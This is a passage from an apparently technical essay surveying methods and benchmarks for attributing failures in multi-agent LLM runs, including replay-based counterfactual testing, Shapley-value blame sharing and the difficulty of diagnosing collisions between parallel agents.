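Many failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the first action after which the correct result could no longer be reached. Only 66 runs (11.1 per cent) contained such an action. In the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still achievable, and by convention the failure is attributed to the step where it gave up. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the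 trace, was therefore right 67 to 96 per cent of the time in the data they examined. The rule did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay.

Instead of relying on annotators, the developers of *Who&When Pro* replayed part of a successful run exactly, inserted an error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed, leaving 12,326 failures with a known cause. But inserted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports wording in the benchmark that can give the error away, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because models already attribute nearly all of them correctly.

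### When both agents did their jobs

The standard formulation assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step and that one error decided the outcome. Neither assumption fits fifty agents working in parallel. Software has to put the actions of all fifty agents into a single sequence before anyone can number the steps.

In the collision over `load_user`, A read the helper file at 10:00, B saved the rename at 10:01 and A saved at 10:02, each acting correctly on what it had read. Any one of these changes would have saved the run:

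| Change | Where in the trace | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator makes A wait until B has finished | Start of the run | Orchestrator |
| A reads the file a little over a minute later | 10:00 | A |
| B keeps `load_user` as a second name for the function | 10:01 | B |
| A checks the helper file again before saving | 10:02 | A |
| The file store rejects work based on an old version | Nowhere | No agent |

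Under the rule of choosing the earliest step, the orchestrator is responsible, which is reasonable because the fault is in how the team works together. But the rule would give the same answer for almost every collision, and the engineer wouldn't learn from it which two of the fifty agents had collided.

If the engineer considers only the workers, the earliest step is A's read at 10:00. But if B's clock is slow, as in the vector clock example, B's rename appears before A's read in the log, and the engineer would blame B instead of A.

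A run may also contain more than one harmful collision. By the earlier estimate, a run with fifty agents would have about 1.8 stale reads that affect a decision. If these occur independently and each breaks the program, about 84 per cent of runs would fail and about 55 per cent would contain at least two harmful collisions. In roughly two-thirds of the failed runs, then, repairing one collision would leave the program broken, so no single step by a worker would meet the definition of a decisive step.

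### Accepting several causes

A failure can have several valid explanations, according to In and colleagues. One expert may think that a team should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code, so they blame different steps. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 failed runs. Three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. The experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. Steps that all three marked come first in the list of things to fix.

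In and colleagues asked models the same question several times and got varied answers that matched different experts' views. They conclude that models do poorly on Who&When largely because it accepts only one correct answer. This probably explains part of the problem, but a model that gives many answers also has more chances to match one of the experts, and an engineer has to check every answer.

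For the renamed function, a list with the orchestrator's plan, B's rename and A's save would be more useful than any one of them. But MP-Bench also assumes that one agent acts at a time, and its experts judged each step separately. A's save and B's rename both look correct on their own, so experts might mark neither, or so few might mark them that they would rank low on the list. MP-Bench's experts disagree about what the agents should have done. Even if they agreed on every fact of the collision, two agents would still be involved, because the failure occurs only when both steps happen in a particular order.

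### Changing a step and running it again

A model that reads a trace can only guess what would have happened if a step had been different. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains that DoVer, a debugging method for teams of agents, tests such guesses by editing a message or a plan. An engineer could similarly tell agent A about the rename just before it saves. If A then used `fetch_user`, the missing information would be enough to explain the broken call, but the test wouldn't show who should have supplied it.

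Counterfactual methods do not always rerun the agents' steps. Liao and colleagues use a model to judge whether a repair would have worked. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces a step and reruns the later steps where it can, but otherwise predicts the result.

Even a real rerun can succeed by luck, as in the tests of SymTrace. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore compares each repair with a placebo. It restores the run to the chosen step, inserts the action a model proposed, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action as the placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

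In one run, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Seven of the 13 models tested rewrote the email at step 43, after which all five attempts succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. All five attempts then failed, while the placebo succeeded three times.

Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra came eighth, but would have come first if the score had measured how often a model chose the same step as the others, so agreement about the cause is a poor substitute for testing whether a repair works. Explaining a failure was easier than preventing it for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 45.2 points when it knew the run had failed and 30.6 when it had to step in during the run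 without knowing the outcome.

### Can replay divide the blame?

*Causal Agent Replay* describes a method that has the model make one decision again and then runs the rest of the task several times. If the failure becomes much rarer, this suggests that the decision mattered. However, redoing an early, irrelevant step can also make the failure rarer, because every later step is redone too, including the one that caused the failure. The method therefore chooses the latest step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference. Who&When defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would save the run, so the two can identify different steps in the same trace.

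When two steps cause a failure only together, examining them one at a time doesn't work, because each appears fully responsible if the other stays wrong. The method divides the blame using *Shapley values*, a game-theory technique for sharing credit. It holds the original decisions in place one after another, in many different orders, and averages how much each adds to the chance of failure.

In a simulated example, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and each went wrong 30 per cent of the time when redone. The run fails 9 per cent of the time if both steps are redone, 30 per cent if one bad decision is kept, and 100 per cent if both are kept. Keeping a step's bad decision adds 21 percentage points to the failure rate if it is kept first and 70 if it is kept second, an average of 45.5. The program's estimates for the two steps were 44 and 45.

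The method would probably miss the collision between A and B. If A decides again with the same old file in its context, it will write `load_user` again, and B will probably make the same sensible rename. The failure rate would hardly change, so the method would assign almost no blame to either agent. It also lets an engineer force a different action or replace what A read, but it can't keep both agents' decisions and change only their order. Its tests used small simulated models with known causes, not teams of agents.

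### Predicting which steps to replay

Testing every step is expensive. Changing each of the 500 operations in the earlier example once, with a new 40-minute run each time, would take almost two weeks if the runs happened one after another. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, try to predict which events are worth replaying:

1. They turn the trace into a graph. Its points are events, such as messages, tool calls and writes to memory, and its lines show how information passed between them.
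2. For each event, they calculate 13 features, including how central it is in the graph and how new its content is.
3. A small statistical model ranks the events without calling a language model.

Their main measure, Branch Recall@5, is the share of the most influential events that the method puts in its top five. A weighted sum of the features scored 0.73. A model trained to rank events, which can also use combinations of features, scored 0.93 on types of trace it had not seen in training. Centrality alone scored 0.74 in the same test, so the weighted sum had no advantage over a single feature.

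Cha and colleagues score these predictions against another program, which removes one event at a time, replays the rest under fixed rules, and measures how much the result and the path to it change. A score of 0.93 therefore means good agreement with that program, not that the method finds the cause of 93 per cent of failures. Most of the traces came from adapted collections of questions, summaries and programming exercises, and only a few from live agents.

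Removing an event is different from correcting it. The program would work without B's rename. It would also work without A's save, but only because A's new code would be missing. The graph would also need a link from A's read to B's rename, and an ordinary trace lacks that link.

Cha and colleagues also trained a similar model on Who&When to find the step that the experts had chosen. It was right in 37 per cent of the runs by automatically assembled teams and 24 per cent of the other runs, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 39 and 19 per cent. Their model had an advantage because it had learned from other runs in the same benchmark. But it used only simple clues such as a step's position and length, so high accuracy on Who&When may not require much understanding of the failure.

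### Are there benchmarks with failures from parallel load?

None of the benchmarks described here deliberately includes failures caused by parallel load, and several exclude runs that might contain them. Zhang and colleagues discarded runs with infrastructure problems because the agents had not completed the task. Canale and Soulis excluded runs that ended in errors from the model service. They also kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three new attempts and replaying its original action led to success no more than 20 per cent of the time. These rules make sense for measuring repairs, but they remove the failures that disappear in a rerun.

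*Who&When Pro* comes closer, since its 18 error types include coordination failures. But each run has one inserted error and one responsible agent, and the runs average only 7.5 steps. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that its published records don't show which steps depended on which others, so software would have to guess those links to find a stale read.

A benchmark for parallel agents could use a scheduler to create collisions on purpose. The correct answer would be the colliding steps and their order, such as A's read, then B's rename, then A's save. A diagnosis would count as correct if changing that order made the run succeed, while the run still failed after a placebo change that kept the original order.
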